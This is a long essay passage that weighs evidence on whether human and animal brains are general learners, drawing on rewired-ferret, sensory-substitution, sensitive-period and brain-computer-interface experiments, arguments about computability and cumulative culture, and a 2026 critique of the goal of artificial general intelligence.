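In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, Cannell (2015) defends almost the opposite view to Cosmides and Tooby's. He proposes that the brain starts with machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout, and a small library of simple circuits, and that everything else in the adult mind is learned. In his account, the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is a set of general-purpose processors, and deeper structures called the basal ganglia learn to route information between them.

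One of his arguments is that the genome is too small to specify a large brain in detail. In an animal with fewer than 1,000 neurons, genes can specify every connection. The human genome holds at most about 6 × 10^9 bits, while the connections in a human brain may store 10^15. So even if the whole genome described the brain, it could specify at most 6 of every million bits.

That is a good argument that genes don't specify human synapses one by one, but a weaker argument against modules, because the genome has room for about 700 one-megabyte programs and a useful bias may need far less space than that. The bee's built-in assumption that the sun is in the east in the morning would fit in a few bytes. Cannell accepts that any practical learner depends on good prior assumptions, though he thinks a small amount is enough.

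He uses "universal" to describe what brains can learn in principle, which is a different standard from the one most people have in mind. He says that a brain's failure to learn something in practice doesn't refute his view, just as a computer can be general-purpose even if it is too slow to finish a calculation within our lifetimes. His view therefore doesn't settle how much a person can learn in a lifetime.

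In the comments under the essay, one reader objected that particular regions of the brain handle particular jobs, in much the same places in different people and even in different species. The reader also asked why, if the cortex is so flexible, people with damage to one region can permanently lose the ability to recognise faces. Cannell replied that damage to the brain's hardware also damages the software it has learned. He suggested that the layout is consistent because a region's job depends on the signals it receives, and the visual cortex is simply where signals from the eyes arrive.

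Reading supports his reply about layout. In literate people, a small patch towards the back of the left hemisphere responds strongly to written words. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen found that it lies in nearly the same place in different people and for different scripts. Writing is too recent for evolution to have built a region for reading, so a consistent location doesn't prove that a region evolved for its current job. The patch may be there because it has suitable connections to areas for vision and speech.

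Experiments on face recognition give mixed evidence. In 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and their colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces lacked the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, but had normal patches for other things they had seen. These monkeys also didn't prefer to look at faces. But in 2008, Yoichi Sugita had found that monkeys with a similar upbringing preferred pictures of faces to pictures of other objects the first time they saw them. The 2017 result suggests that experience builds the face patches, while Sugita's suggests that an inherited interest in faces may help to provide that experience.

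The reader who had asked about brain damage also mentioned newborn horses, which can walk and follow their mothers within hours of birth. Cannell conceded that the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, contains a library of inherited movements, so his claim is mainly about the cortex. His main evidence comes from rewired ferrets and from blind people who use other senses to perceive their surroundings.

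### How well the rewired ferrets saw

In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur tested whether ferrets could see with the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Soon after the ferrets were born, the researchers cut the nerve fibres that carry signals from the ears to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the auditory cortex. They also removed some of the places where fibres from the eyes usually end. Some of those fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus instead.

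The researchers rewired only the left half of the brain, which handles the right half of the visual field, so each ferret could still see normally on its left. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light on the left. When the researchers then showed them lights on the right, the ferrets went to the spout for lights, so they evidently treated the signals as visual even though the signals were reaching the auditory cortex.

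One reader who disagreed with Cannell suggested that in experiments like this the original visual areas might still be processing what the animals see. The ferret researchers had tested this by destroying the remaining visual relay on the rewired side. The ferrets still responded to lights on the right as lights, but could no longer do so after the researchers destroyed the auditory cortex as well.

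The rewired ferrets could tell coarse stripes from fine ones, but their vision was less sharp than through their normal visual pathway, so they needed wider stripes. In a companion study, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur found that neurons in the rewired cortex responded to edges at particular angles, about as selectively as neurons in normal visual cortex. Neurons that responded most to similar angles also clustered together, but in a less orderly pattern than usual.

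This is strong evidence that the auditory cortex isn't restricted to sound, but weaker evidence that any part of the cortex can learn anything. The surgery took place in newborn animals, and both seeing and hearing require the brain to find patterns in a stream of signals from a sense organ. A reader of Cannell's essay made this point by calling the results "sensory input remapping". The ferrets learned to see with an unusual part of the brain, but they didn't learn any task that an ordinary ferret can't, so the experiment doesn't show that rewiring, or the flexibility it revealed, widens the range of things a ferret can learn.

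### Seeing with the skin and hearing the shape of a room

Blind people have learned to recognise objects from a camera image felt on their backs. In 1969, Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues connected a television camera to a dentist's chair with 400 small vibrating points in its back, which reproduced the picture on the sitter's skin. With practice, people who moved the camera themselves learned to recognise objects such as a telephone or a cup. After a while, they perceived the objects as being in front of them and stopped noticing the sensations on their backs.

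The picture was very crude, since the optic nerve has about 2,500 times as many fibres as the chair had points. Later devices stimulated the tongue. In 2001, Eliana Sampaio, Stéphane Maris and Bach-y-Rita gave blind people a standard eye test with a tongue device. Before training, their average acuity was 20/860, so they had to be 20 feet away to make out what a person with normal sight can from 860 feet. Nine hours of training doubled their acuity.

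Some blind people click their tongues and use the echoes to detect objects. In 2011, Lore Thaler, Stephen Arnott and Melvyn Goodale scanned the brains of two blind men who were expert at this. They played the men recordings of clicks, with and without the faint echoes. The echoes produced extra activity in the part of the cortex that sighted people use for vision, but not in the auditory cortex.

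A scan can't show whether the activity is useful. In 1997, Leonardo Cohen and his colleagues tested this for touch by using magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the visual cortex of people who had been blind from an early age. The pulses made them misread Braille but had no such effect on sighted people reading raised letters by touch. So the visual cortex seems to help some blind people read.

The visual cortex of blind Braille readers may not have changed its function as much as it seems. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) that brain regions don't take on entirely new functions, even early in life. In their view, the connections and abilities involved are already present, and practice or the loss of a sense strengthens them. If so, visual cortex helps with Braille because it could always process the layout of shapes, whichever sense supplied them.

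The disagreement is about what a piece of cortex does. Whichever side is right, blind people learned to recognise objects from images felt on their skin, which none of their ancestors had needed to do. By the practical standard, this is evidence of broad learning. But they were still learning about objects in three-dimensional space, so the result doesn't show how people would cope with an input that lacked that structure.

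### When learning comes too late

The age at which an animal receives a new input can matter more than what the input is. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that if they closed one of a kitten's eyes for its first three months, few cells in its visual cortex responded to that eye afterwards. Closing an eye for six days in the fourth or fifth week of life had a similar effect, but closing an adult cat's eye for more than a year had no detectable effect.

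People have similar sensitive periods, when experience has an unusually large and lasting effect. Some babies are born with dense cataracts that let them see only light and dark. In 2001, Richard Le Grand, Daphne Maurer and their colleagues tested people who had been treated for such cataracts at two to six months old. More than nine years after treatment, they still could not reliably tell apart faces that differed only in the spacing of the features, although they did as well as other people when the features themselves differed.

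Language shows a similar effect. In 2002, Rachel Mayberry and her colleagues compared deaf and hearing adults who had all learned English in school. Deaf people who had signed since early childhood did well on grammar tests, and so did hearing people who had grown up speaking another language. Deaf people with little access to any language in early childhood did much worse.

These findings are evidence of a limit on learning. Nine years of looking at faces is much more practice than any laboratory experiment provides, yet it did not make up for a few missing months. But the limit is on when a person can learn, since almost everyone can learn these skills if the experience comes early enough. Sensitive periods therefore restrict what an adult can learn, but they do not show that humans as a species are unable to learn the task.

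### What has been tested of LeCun's scrambled nerve

LeCun expects that an infant with a randomly scrambled optic nerve would never see well. To get that effect, someone would have to connect the nerve's fibres to the wrong endpoints and keep them there, because the fibres are already partly scrambled on the way to the brain. In 1979, Jonathan Horton, Margaret Greenwood and Hubel found that fibres from neighbouring points of a cat's retina don't stay together in the optic nerve. They regain their order at the far end, where chemical markers guide each one to roughly the right place and the activity of neighbouring cells refines the map. Goggles that moved every point of the scene to a different, randomly chosen place would have the same effect as miswiring the endpoints.

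Researchers have tested orderly changes of this kind. In the 1890s, the psychologist George Stratton wore a lens that turned his view upside down and swapped left with right. He was clumsy at first, but by the end of eight days he could move around with little difficulty. In the 1940s, Roger Sperry rotated newts' eyes by half a turn. The newts lunged downwards when he offered food above them and, unlike Stratton, never corrected the mistake for as long as Sperry tested them. Both changes kept neighbouring points together, as did the surgery on the ferrets, whose auditory cortex developed an orderly map of the retina.

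Nobody seems to have tested a random scramble of the retina's connections in a mammal, but calculation can still rule out some explanations for why the child would fail. One is a lack of storage. A million fibres can be arranged in about 2^18,500,000 orders, so recording the correct one takes about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes. A brain with 10^15 changeable bits has ample room for that.

The child would also have enough data. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a learner can work out which fibres carry signals from neighbouring points by noticing which ones tend to be active at the same time. In 2007, Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and their colleagues showed that a computer could do this. They scrambled images of about a thousand pixels, always in the same way, and the computer recovered each pixel's approximate position from about a thousand images,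 far fewer than a child sees in a day.

The remaining explanation is LeCun's own, that the wiring is too local. The computer could compare any pixel with any other, while a neuron in the visual cortex receives most of its connections from within a few millimetres. If signals from two neighbouring points of the scene arrive several centimetres apart in the cortex, no single neuron may be able to detect that they go together. This seems plausible. It would mean that human vision is specialised for unscrambled scenes, though these are the only kind people see in ordinary life.

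### Shuffling the connections of a monkey's motor cortex

Researchers have carried out a small version of LeCun's scramble on the brain's output. In a brain-computer interface, electrodes record neurons and a computer uses a formula to turn their activity into cursor movements. The researchers choose the formula, so they know exactly which patterns of activity will move the cursor in each direction. They can change the formula and see whether the animal learns the new one.

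Patrick Sadtler, Aaron Batista, Byron Yu and their colleagues did this with rhesus monkeys in 2014. They recorded about 90 neurons or small groups of neurons in the motor cortex, which controls movement. The activity of many of these neurons rose and fell together, so 10 numbers captured most of the shared variation. If each one had varied independently, describing the activity at any moment would have taken about 90 numbers. The patterns those 10 numbers can describe make up the population's existing repertoire, which the researchers called its intrinsic manifold.

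An example with four imaginary neurons shows why the repertoire matters. Suppose A and B always fire at the same rate as each other, and so do C and D. The cursor's speed to the right is (A + B) − (C + D). The researchers could make two kinds of change.

- They could reverse the formula to (C + D) − (A + B). The monkey can still use its familiar patterns, and only has to learn which one now moves the cursor right.
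- They could swap B with C, which gives (A + C) − (B + D). Since A equals B and C equals D, the answer is always zero. The cursor won't move until the monkey learns to fire A and B at different rates.

The real changes were less extreme, and the researchers chose them so that they should have been about equally hard at first. In some sessions, they reshuffled how the 10 combined signals drove the cursor, which left the useful patterns inside the repertoire. In others, they reshuffled which neurons contributed to which signal, which required patterns outside it. Within a few hours, the monkeys largely regained control after the first kind of change, but they improved much less after the second, and often hardly at all.

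In 2018, Matthew Golub and other members of the group looked at how the monkeys had learned the easier changes. The monkeys kept producing almost the same set of patterns but reassigned them to different movements, even when slightly different patterns would have given them better control.

A few hours may be too short to show what a monkey can learn, so Emily Oby and her colleagues gave monkeys several days to practise with formulas that required patterns of activity outside the repertoire. In 2019, they reported that the monkeys' control improved and that new patterns had appeared. Because the researchers had set the formulas themselves, they could confirm that the new patterns caused the improvement. So the boundary that Sadtler and his colleagues found was a limit on how quickly the monkeys learned.

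Neurons also go through their patterns in a characteristic order. In 2025, Oby and her colleagues tested whether monkeys could change that order. When a monkey moved the cursor from one target to another and back, its neural activity took a different route each way. The researchers displayed the activity so that the two routes looked different on the screen, which gave the monkeys a chance to see and change them, but the routes stayed much the same. The monkeys also failed to follow one of the natural routes in reverse when they had to keep the cursor within a permitted path to earn a reward.

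The researchers took this as evidence that the network's connections determine how activity unfolds. But their tests were short, so the result doesn't show what the monkeys could do with more time. Sadtler's monkeys also seemed unable to produce new patterns until Oby and her colleagues gave them several days.

These experiments show that existing connections make some short rules much harder to learn than others, but not that biology fixed the difference. The monkeys were adults that had spent years reaching, climbing and picking things up, so habit may explain why some of their neurons fired together. The monkeys also had to do the tasks using about 90 neurons that the researchers had chosen. A monkey that can't reverse a sequence of activity in those neurons might have no trouble with a task that needs a reversed movement, because it can use other neurons.

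### Location and breadth

Both sides of the dispute about modules often use evidence about *where* the brain does something to support conclusions about *how much* it can learn. But a brain with a single learning method could process faces in the same place in everyone because of where its inputs arrive, and a module in a modular brain could move into vacant cortex. Brain maps, the effects of local damage and the ferrets' sharpness of vision are therefore weak evidence about the range of tasks a brain can learn.

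A finding bears on that range when a learner gains an ability, or fails to gain one despite suitable experience. Blind people gained one from vibrations on their backs. The people with early cataracts failed to gain one in nine years. This is the clearest limit on human learning among these results, though it depends on age. Monkeys took days instead of hours to master the shuffled interfaces, which supports the idea that brains strongly favour some rules, but not that they can learn only those. Sperry's newts never learned to aim correctly, but Stratton adapted to a similar change. The monkeys made no progress in reversing the order of their neural activity, and nobody yet knows whether weeks of practice would change that.

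## Whether time, writing and other people remove the limits

Most experiments on learning test what one brain can do unaided within hours or weeks. But people can spend years on a problem, write things down and get help. LeCun and Hassabis argued publicly in December 2025 about whether that makes humans general.

### LeCun against Hassabis

LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that general intelligence doesn't exist and that people's sense of being general is an illusion. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) lists some of his comparisons. A computer easily beats people at chess, a calculator does sums faster and more accurately, and many animals are better at some tasks.

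Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, he called brains "extremely general" and described them as approximate Turing machines, which could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

LeCun answered that the two of them disagreed mostly about vocabulary. He accepted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said that people would be hopelessly inefficient at most computations. He compared this to a two-layer neural network, which can approximate any function in theory but would need an impractical number of units for most interesting ones. Goldfeder and colleagues later gave much the same reply, and added that human attention is also finite.

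LeCun also said that people are terrible at chess, but Hassabis found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He granted that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best player ever, has limited memory and time and so may not play perfectly.

Designing the Boeing 747 is better evidence that humans are general learners than inventing chess, because people could adjust the rules of chess to suit themselves but had to work within the laws of aerodynamics. However, a 747 has about six million parts, and a person who spent one minute learning about each would need 50 years of full-time work. The aircraft therefore shows what thousands of people can do together with extensive written records.

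### Computing anything on paper

Turing based his 1936 definition of computation on a clerk doing sums on squared paper. A Turing machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and symbol, a table specifies what to write in the square, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. Turing showed that one such machine can do the work of any other if someone first writes the other machine's table on its paper. A device that can do this, given unlimited memory, is Turing complete.

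People can follow tables like this. The universal machine that Marvin Minsky published in 1962 has seven states and four symbols, so its table has at most 28 lines. Turing wrote in 1948 that a disciplined man with paper, a pencil and an eraser is "in effect a universal machine".

With paper, people can also apply rules that are too large to memorize. Suppose an arbitrary rule classifies papayas as tasty or not tasty for every combination of 30 yes/no features. It has 1,073,741,824 answers. Memorizing them at 10 bits per second would take a person about 3.4 years without sleep. Written down at 5,000 answers per page and 500 pages per volume, the answers would fill 430 volumes. A person could look up a papaya as follows:

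1. Write 1 for each feature the papaya has and 0 for each one it lacks, always in the same order, and read the result as a binary number. Suppose it is 700,000,003.
2. Divide by 5,000. The result is 140,000 with 3 left over, so the answer comes after 140,000 full pages and three more answers.
3. Divide 140,000 by 500. The result is exactly 280, so the answer is in volume 281, on the first page.
4. Read the fourth answer on that page.

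This takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of papayas. But each extra feature doubles the size of the library. For 100 features, the table would weigh about as much as Mars, even with 5,000 answers on each side of every sheet. If every atom in the observable universe could store one answer, the largest table that would fit is one for 265 features. Paper therefore helps little with arbitrary functions of LeCun's million inputs unless the supply is unlimited.

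Useful programs are usually short enough to write down, so time is a bigger obstacle than paper. Turing and David Champernowne designed a chess program before any computer could run it. In 1952, Turing carried out its instructions by hand in a game against a colleague, Alick Glennie. Each move took about half an hour, and the program lost. A modern processor executes billions of instructions per second, while a person taking ten seconds per instruction would need about 317 years to carry out one billion. In principle, Carlsen could match the best chess program by working through its instructions on paper, but he would run out of time before making his first move.

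Turing completeness is also too common to be a good measure of generality. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, is Turing complete, and a home computer from 1980 would be too if it had unlimited memory. Neither learns unless someone gives it a program that learns.

### Following a rule, finding it and understanding it

The Turing argument shows that people with enough time and paper can follow any rule written as a program, but not that they could find the rule from examples or understand why it works.

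In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of enormous tables of logarithms. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, several skilled calculators reduced them to simple sums, and a much larger group of workers did the sums. Charles Babbage later reported that nine-tenths of these workers knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they were usually more accurate than the workers who knew more.

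In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a more extreme case, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following an English rule book for manipulating the symbols. Searle was arguing that a computer doesn't understand a language just by running a program. Some critics reply that the man and the rule book together understand Chinese, but hardly anyone claims that the man himself has learned it.

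Hassabis's claim was about learning, though, and a person can follow a learning program by hand like any other program. This sometimes lets people learn rules they could never find by intuition. Nobody could find a parity rule with 100 features just by studying examples, but an ordinary person with paper and an algebraic method that others discovered can find it from 110 examples. This takes about 200,000 single-digit additions, or about 55 hours at one per second.

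No method can recover an arbitrary rule from a sample, and nobody knows a fast method for learning parity rules when some of the sample's answers are wrong. If brains are approximately Turing machines, as Hassabis says, Putnam's argument also applies to people, so they could not learn every computable sequence even with unlimited time.

### Whether people can understand everything

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes a stronger claim than Hassabis. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", able to create any explanation that any being could. He reasons that a universal computer can simulate every physical process, including the workings of any possible mind, so a human with enough memory and time could have any thought an alien could.

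Deutsch adds that systems often become universal in a single jump. The Romans had to keep adding symbols to write larger numbers, but with ten digits and a rule about their position, people can write every whole number. He thinks the ability to make and criticise explanations is similar, so there is no halfway version that works only for some subjects. He also compares belief in an incomprehensible part of the world to belief in the supernatural, because if such a part affected things we think we understand, we would have no good reason to trust our explanations of those things either.

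The argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding. If a clerk simulated an alien physicist on paper, the simulated alien might understand its own theory without the clerk understanding it, just as the man in Searle's Chinese room answers in Chinese without understanding the language. Deutsch could reply that the clerk might learn to think like the alien instead of simulating it. That would require a brain to take on new ways of thinking as freely as a computer loads programs. The monkeys that needed days to produce unfamiliar patterns of activity in their motor cortex are a reason to doubt that brains can do this.

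Deutsch also says that nobody yet knows how human creativity works, so it is hard to be confident that human creativity is universal. People might be able to express every explanation but be so strongly biased that they would never think of some of them, even in billions of years.

Noam Chomsky holds the opposite view. Since the 1970s, he has distinguished *problems*, which human minds may be able to solve, from *mysteries*, which they can't. In one example, a rat can learn complicated mazes but not one in which it must turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky argues that human minds are also products of biology, so they should have limits too, just as the inheritance that lets a human embryo grow arms prevents it from growing wings.

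Jerry Fodor called this kind of limit epistemic boundedness. He argued in 1983 that any mind with a definite structure is likely to have it, whether or not the mind consists of modules. His 1975 account of learning suggests how such a limit could arise. He claimed that people learn a concept by forming a hypothesis and testing it, so they can't learn a concept that they have no way of expressing. Similarly, the papaya-eater who considers only six rules can't learn any other rule.

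But a few basic concepts can express a great deal. "And", "or" and "not" can express every Boolean function, and a mental language as rich as a programming language could express every computable rule. So if Fodor's argument is right, it mainly rules out learning concepts that can't be built from the ones people start with.

Colin McGinn thinks that understanding the link between brain and consciousness requires such a concept. In 1989, he defined a mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't produce an understanding of it. People know consciousness by introspection and the brain through their senses, and neither shows them both. McGinn argues that reasoning from what the senses show leads only to more concepts of the same kind, so people will never grasp what connects the two. He believes that the connection is natural and that a different kind of mind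 might understand it easily.

McGinn's account of reasoning seems too restrictive, because physicists have arrived at concepts unlike anything they can observe, such as curved space-time. In 1995 Daniel Dennett raised a broader objection to both Chomsky and McGinn, arguing that a rat isn't puzzled by prime numbers because it can't understand questions about them, whereas people do understand questions about consciousness and free will. Dennett also pointed out that among all possible books there must be a best explanation of consciousness in under 500 pages of short English sentences, and people could understand every sentence. But they may still not understand the explanation as a whole, just as students often follow each line of a proof without seeing why it works. Even the best book of that length might not explain consciousness well enough.

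People may also disagree about what counts as understanding. Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argued in 2017 that people can discover and use a correct theory even if they never find it intuitive. For example, physicists make extremely accurate predictions with quantum mechanics, although many say they can't picture what it describes.

Chomsky is probably right that human minds have limits, since it would be surprising if evolution had produced a mind without any. But neither he nor McGinn has identified a human equivalent of the prime-number maze, which would be a short rule that people never find but another learner finds easily. Consciousness is still unexplained, but no other learner has explained it either, and people took centuries to answer many other questions.

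### What a population can know

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces much of human thinking to limits on time, computation and communication. Everything a person learns has to come from one lifetime of experience, which is about 700,000 hours if they live to 80. Each person has one brain with fixed processing power, and can't copy its contents into anyone else's.

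Griffiths uses Rubik's cube to show how people cope with limited computation. Every position has a solution of 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have so little structure that using them requires a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers use methods that require about 50 moves and fit into a short booklet. People therefore settle for longer solutions that they can remember and teach.

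He sees language, teaching, writing and specialisation as ways around the other two limits. A teacher can't pass on a lifetime of experience but can choose the most useful examples. A specialist sees far more cases of one kind than a generalist does, and people can still learn from a book after its author dies.

Combining many brains doesn't help much with arbitrary functions. If each of eight billion brains has 10^15 changeable bits, together they could store any function of 82 inputs, compared with 49 for a single brain. But for structured tasks, eight billion times as much storage helps enormously, as long as people can share what they know.

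A group can track evidence in a way that none of its members does. Griffiths suggests that culture can work like a particle filter, a method from computer science. Suppose half of a population believes theory A and half believes theory B. They then observe something that had a probability of 90 percent under A and 30 percent under B. If young people choose whom to learn from in proportion to how probable the observation was under that person's theory, 75 percent of the next generation will believe A. After another such observation, 90 percent of the following generation will.

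These are the probabilities that Bayes's rule gives for theory A, although each person just believes one theory and calculates nothing. In the chains of students who learned to match bars, each student's examples came only from the previous student, so the original rule usually faded. Here, each generation also sees something new about the world. But this process can only choose between theories that somebody already believes, so if everyone believes A or B and the truth is C, copying alone will never lead them to C.

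### Evidence that culture accumulates

In 2012, Lewis Dean and his colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and nursery-school children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught and copied one another and shared their rewards, and those who received more of this help got further. The experiment shows how children learn from one another, though a box designed by humans may have suited them better than it suited the other animals.

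People can also improve a technology without understanding it. In an experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex and his colleagues asked students to make a wheel roll faster down a track by sliding four weights along its spokes. Each student had five attempts and passed on some of the results to the next student in a chain of five. The wheels became faster along the chain, but later students understood no better than earlier ones what made a wheel fast. In other chains, students also passed on their theories, which were often incomplete and discouraged the next student from exploring other possibilities.

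Traditional ways of preparing food can be just as hard to understand. Bitter cassava releases cyanide, so Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave the solid parts for two days before baking them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich points out that boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but the remaining cyanide can poison people over years. A person learning alone has little hope of finding the whole sequence, because skipping a step would probably cause no noticeable harm for a long time. Once a community has found it, a child can learn it by helping a parent.

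Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, find no evidence that chimpanzees have built up tools or tool-use sequences of more than about five parts. Humans kept combining older techniques. By 100,000 years ago, people were making ochre pigment with kits that drew on pigment-making, fire and shellfish gathering, which had appeared at different times.

Migliano and Vinicius attribute much of the difference to social life. A male chimpanzee may watch about 20 other adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer may watch more than 300 people. Chimpanzee hierarchies also make it risky to sit close to a skilled individual and watch. They conclude that hierarchy, more than an inability to imitate, prevents chimpanzees from copying each other accurately. Because their argument relies largely on comparing living apes with living hunter-gatherers,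 it is hard to separate the effects of social life from the effects of brain differences. Social life can't be the whole explanation, though, because even apes raised among humans don't acquire the full range of human skills.

If humans owe much of their range of skills to culture, that range belongs partly to populations. Individuals benefit too, because they can learn methods such as algebra that make other tasks easier. But nobody can learn more than a fraction of what their society knows, and the fraction shrinks as knowledge grows. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that American inventors were getting their first patents at older ages, specialising more, and working in teams more often.

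### Blind spots that groups share

Stuart Armstrong argues in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 LessWrong essay, that people in organisations, or people with computers, come closer to general intelligence than individuals do, but have their own blind spots. An organisation may give its members the wrong incentives, and communication between people and computers can fail. He suggests that the underlying problem may be that it is very hard to make intelligence work across many subjects.

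Armstrong also says that people would be hopeless at predicting a complicated Turing machine chosen at random, and would probably score very low on the scale that ranks AIXI highest. One reader replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict such a machine. The reader is right that this example doesn't single out humans, and LeCun's count of functions doesn't either, for the same reason.

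Armstrong's point about institutions is more useful because researchers can test it. Science, for example, is supposed to correct individual mistakes. In 2014, Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 social-science experiments that had gone through the same selection process. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies that found nothing, mainly because researchers rarely wrote up the null results. Anyone who read only the published studies would get a distorted picture, however many they read.

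Adding more people may not help if they all have the same bias. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes/no question and make their mistakes independently. If each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if a shared bias reduces each person's chance to 40 percent, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time.

LeCun's claim that people can't perceive their own blind spots is too strong. People can't normally see ultraviolet light, yet Johann Ritter discovered it in 1801 when he noticed that a silver compound darkened just beyond the violet end of a spectrum. Instruments have since revealed radio waves, atoms and much else that human senses can't detect. In each case, the hidden thing affected something people could already observe, and someone thought to investigate the effect. Such discoveries show that people can find out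 about things their brains can't perceive, though they don't show how many other patterns people are still missing.

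## What the argument implies for machines meant to learn anything

Several companies say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do, or learn to do, whatever people can. In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, argued that this goal is misconceived. They claim that human intelligence isn't general, that existing definitions of AGI fail, that specialised machines will beat general ones, and that researchers should aim for machines that adapt quickly to useful tasks. Any of these claims could be right even if the others are wrong.

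### Whether "general" is the wrong word

The case against human generality rests partly on comparisons with other learners. Goldfeder and colleagues say that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. Like LeCun's own remarks about chess, this concerns how well people play rather than whether they can learn the game. They also cite echolocation, which they say humans can't do at a high level, although some blind people learn it.

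The paper sorts definitions of AGI by whether a machine must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include everything, everything humans can do, or only the important part. It then applies three tests.

- A goal must be feasible. Legg and Hutter's definition fails, according to the paper, because no finite machine can do well in every computable environment.
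- A definition that claims generality must really be general. Every definition that refers to human abilities fails this test.
- Researchers must be able to measure progress. OpenAI's definition, which requires machines to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, fails because testers would need an endless list of jobs.

The first objection leaves out the fact that a machine can score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure without doing well everywhere. The second is about the word "general". Patients understand the title "general practitioner" even though such a doctor can't treat every disease. In the blog post *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion*, morningstar-daemon (2025) had already objected that LeCun could deny human generality only by counting all possible problems in all possible universes.

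Goldfeder and his co-authors reply that the name a field gives its goal affects what researchers build. If they think of humans as general, they may try to copy humans and neglect useful tasks that people can't do. This is a good reason not to use human abilities as the upper limit, whatever we call the goal.

The paper proposes its own goal, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning a machine that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range. It proposes measuring such a machine by how fast it learns. Most people would call this machine general. The goal also has trouble meeting the paper's third test, because measuring learning speed requires choosing tasks, just as measuring performance does. The paper does not specify what makes a task useful.

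### From "no best learner" to "specialists win"

The paper's most important step is to infer from the no-free-lunch theorems that specialists will outperform generalists. But the theorems imply that specialists and generalists perform equally well when averaged over all possible tasks, and don't show which will have better assumptions about the tasks people care about.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a learner with finite energy should do better by concentrating on a few tasks, because dividing its energy among infinitely many would leave almost none for each. But a learner doesn't have to divide its energy equally. If it gives half to the most important task, a quarter to the next, and so on, the first ten tasks get 99.9 percent.

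The argument also depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of 100 tasks takes 100 units of effort to learn from scratch, and 90 of those units go to skills that all the tasks share, such as reading instructions and planning ahead. Training 100 separate specialists takes 10,000 units. A single system that learns the shared skills once needs 90 + 100 × 10 = 1,090. If the tasks had nothing in common, the single system would also need 10,000 units.

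However, someone who cares about only one of the tasks could spend all 1,090 units on it and might get a better system for that task. Whether they do depends on how much the tasks share and how much further effort on a single task improves performance.

Learning several tasks together can also do harm. In negative transfer, two tasks pull the same connections in a network in different directions, and performance on one or both gets worse. According to a theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), a general model that makes the best possible predictions across all its tasks avoids this harm, because it also matches every specialist on that specialist's own task. Suppose a papaya's taste depends only on its softness, but whether it will survive a sea voyage depends on its colour as well. A specialist in taste can ignore colour,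 while a model that predicts both has to keep track of it. If the general model's predictions are the best possible, it predicts taste as well as the specialist does and does better whenever colour matters.

The theorem assumes a general model with no avoidable error, so it doesn't show that a machine with limited memory can be that broad without losing accuracy. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) considers limits on computing and describes a general predictor that can nearly match any expert predictor, at least when it has much more computing power than the expert. On this account, the specialist's advantage is that it needs less computation.

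The paper's analogies with living things are weaker than its point about cost. It notes that an organism suited to many environments is rarely the best suited to any one, and that competition eliminates firms that perform too poorly. In a blog reply, Natnael Getahun (March 2026) objects that organisms have to live with such limits, while engineers can change a machine's design, costs and computing power. He agrees that humans are specialised but would rather reduce negative transfer than give up on general systems. He also questions the paper's slogan that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry, asking why one machine shouldn't do both if it were cheap and very good at them. A column in Machine Learning Times, *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, supports the paper's position.

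An exception in the paper makes its claim about specialists hard to test. The paper says that a machine asked to fold both proteins and laundry won't match a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization". Many large language models contain groups of connections called experts and send each piece of text through only a few of them. If that counts as specialisation, a general model that beats every specialist wouldn't refute the claim, because the exception would cover it. But anyone deciding whether to build one broad system or many narrow ones needs to know how the whole system performs, however it divides the work internally.

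### How specialists have fared against general models

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, is the paper's main example of a successful specialist. It was far more accurate than earlier methods. A general-purpose assistant that needed a protein's shape would presumably do best to run AlphaFold or a similar program.

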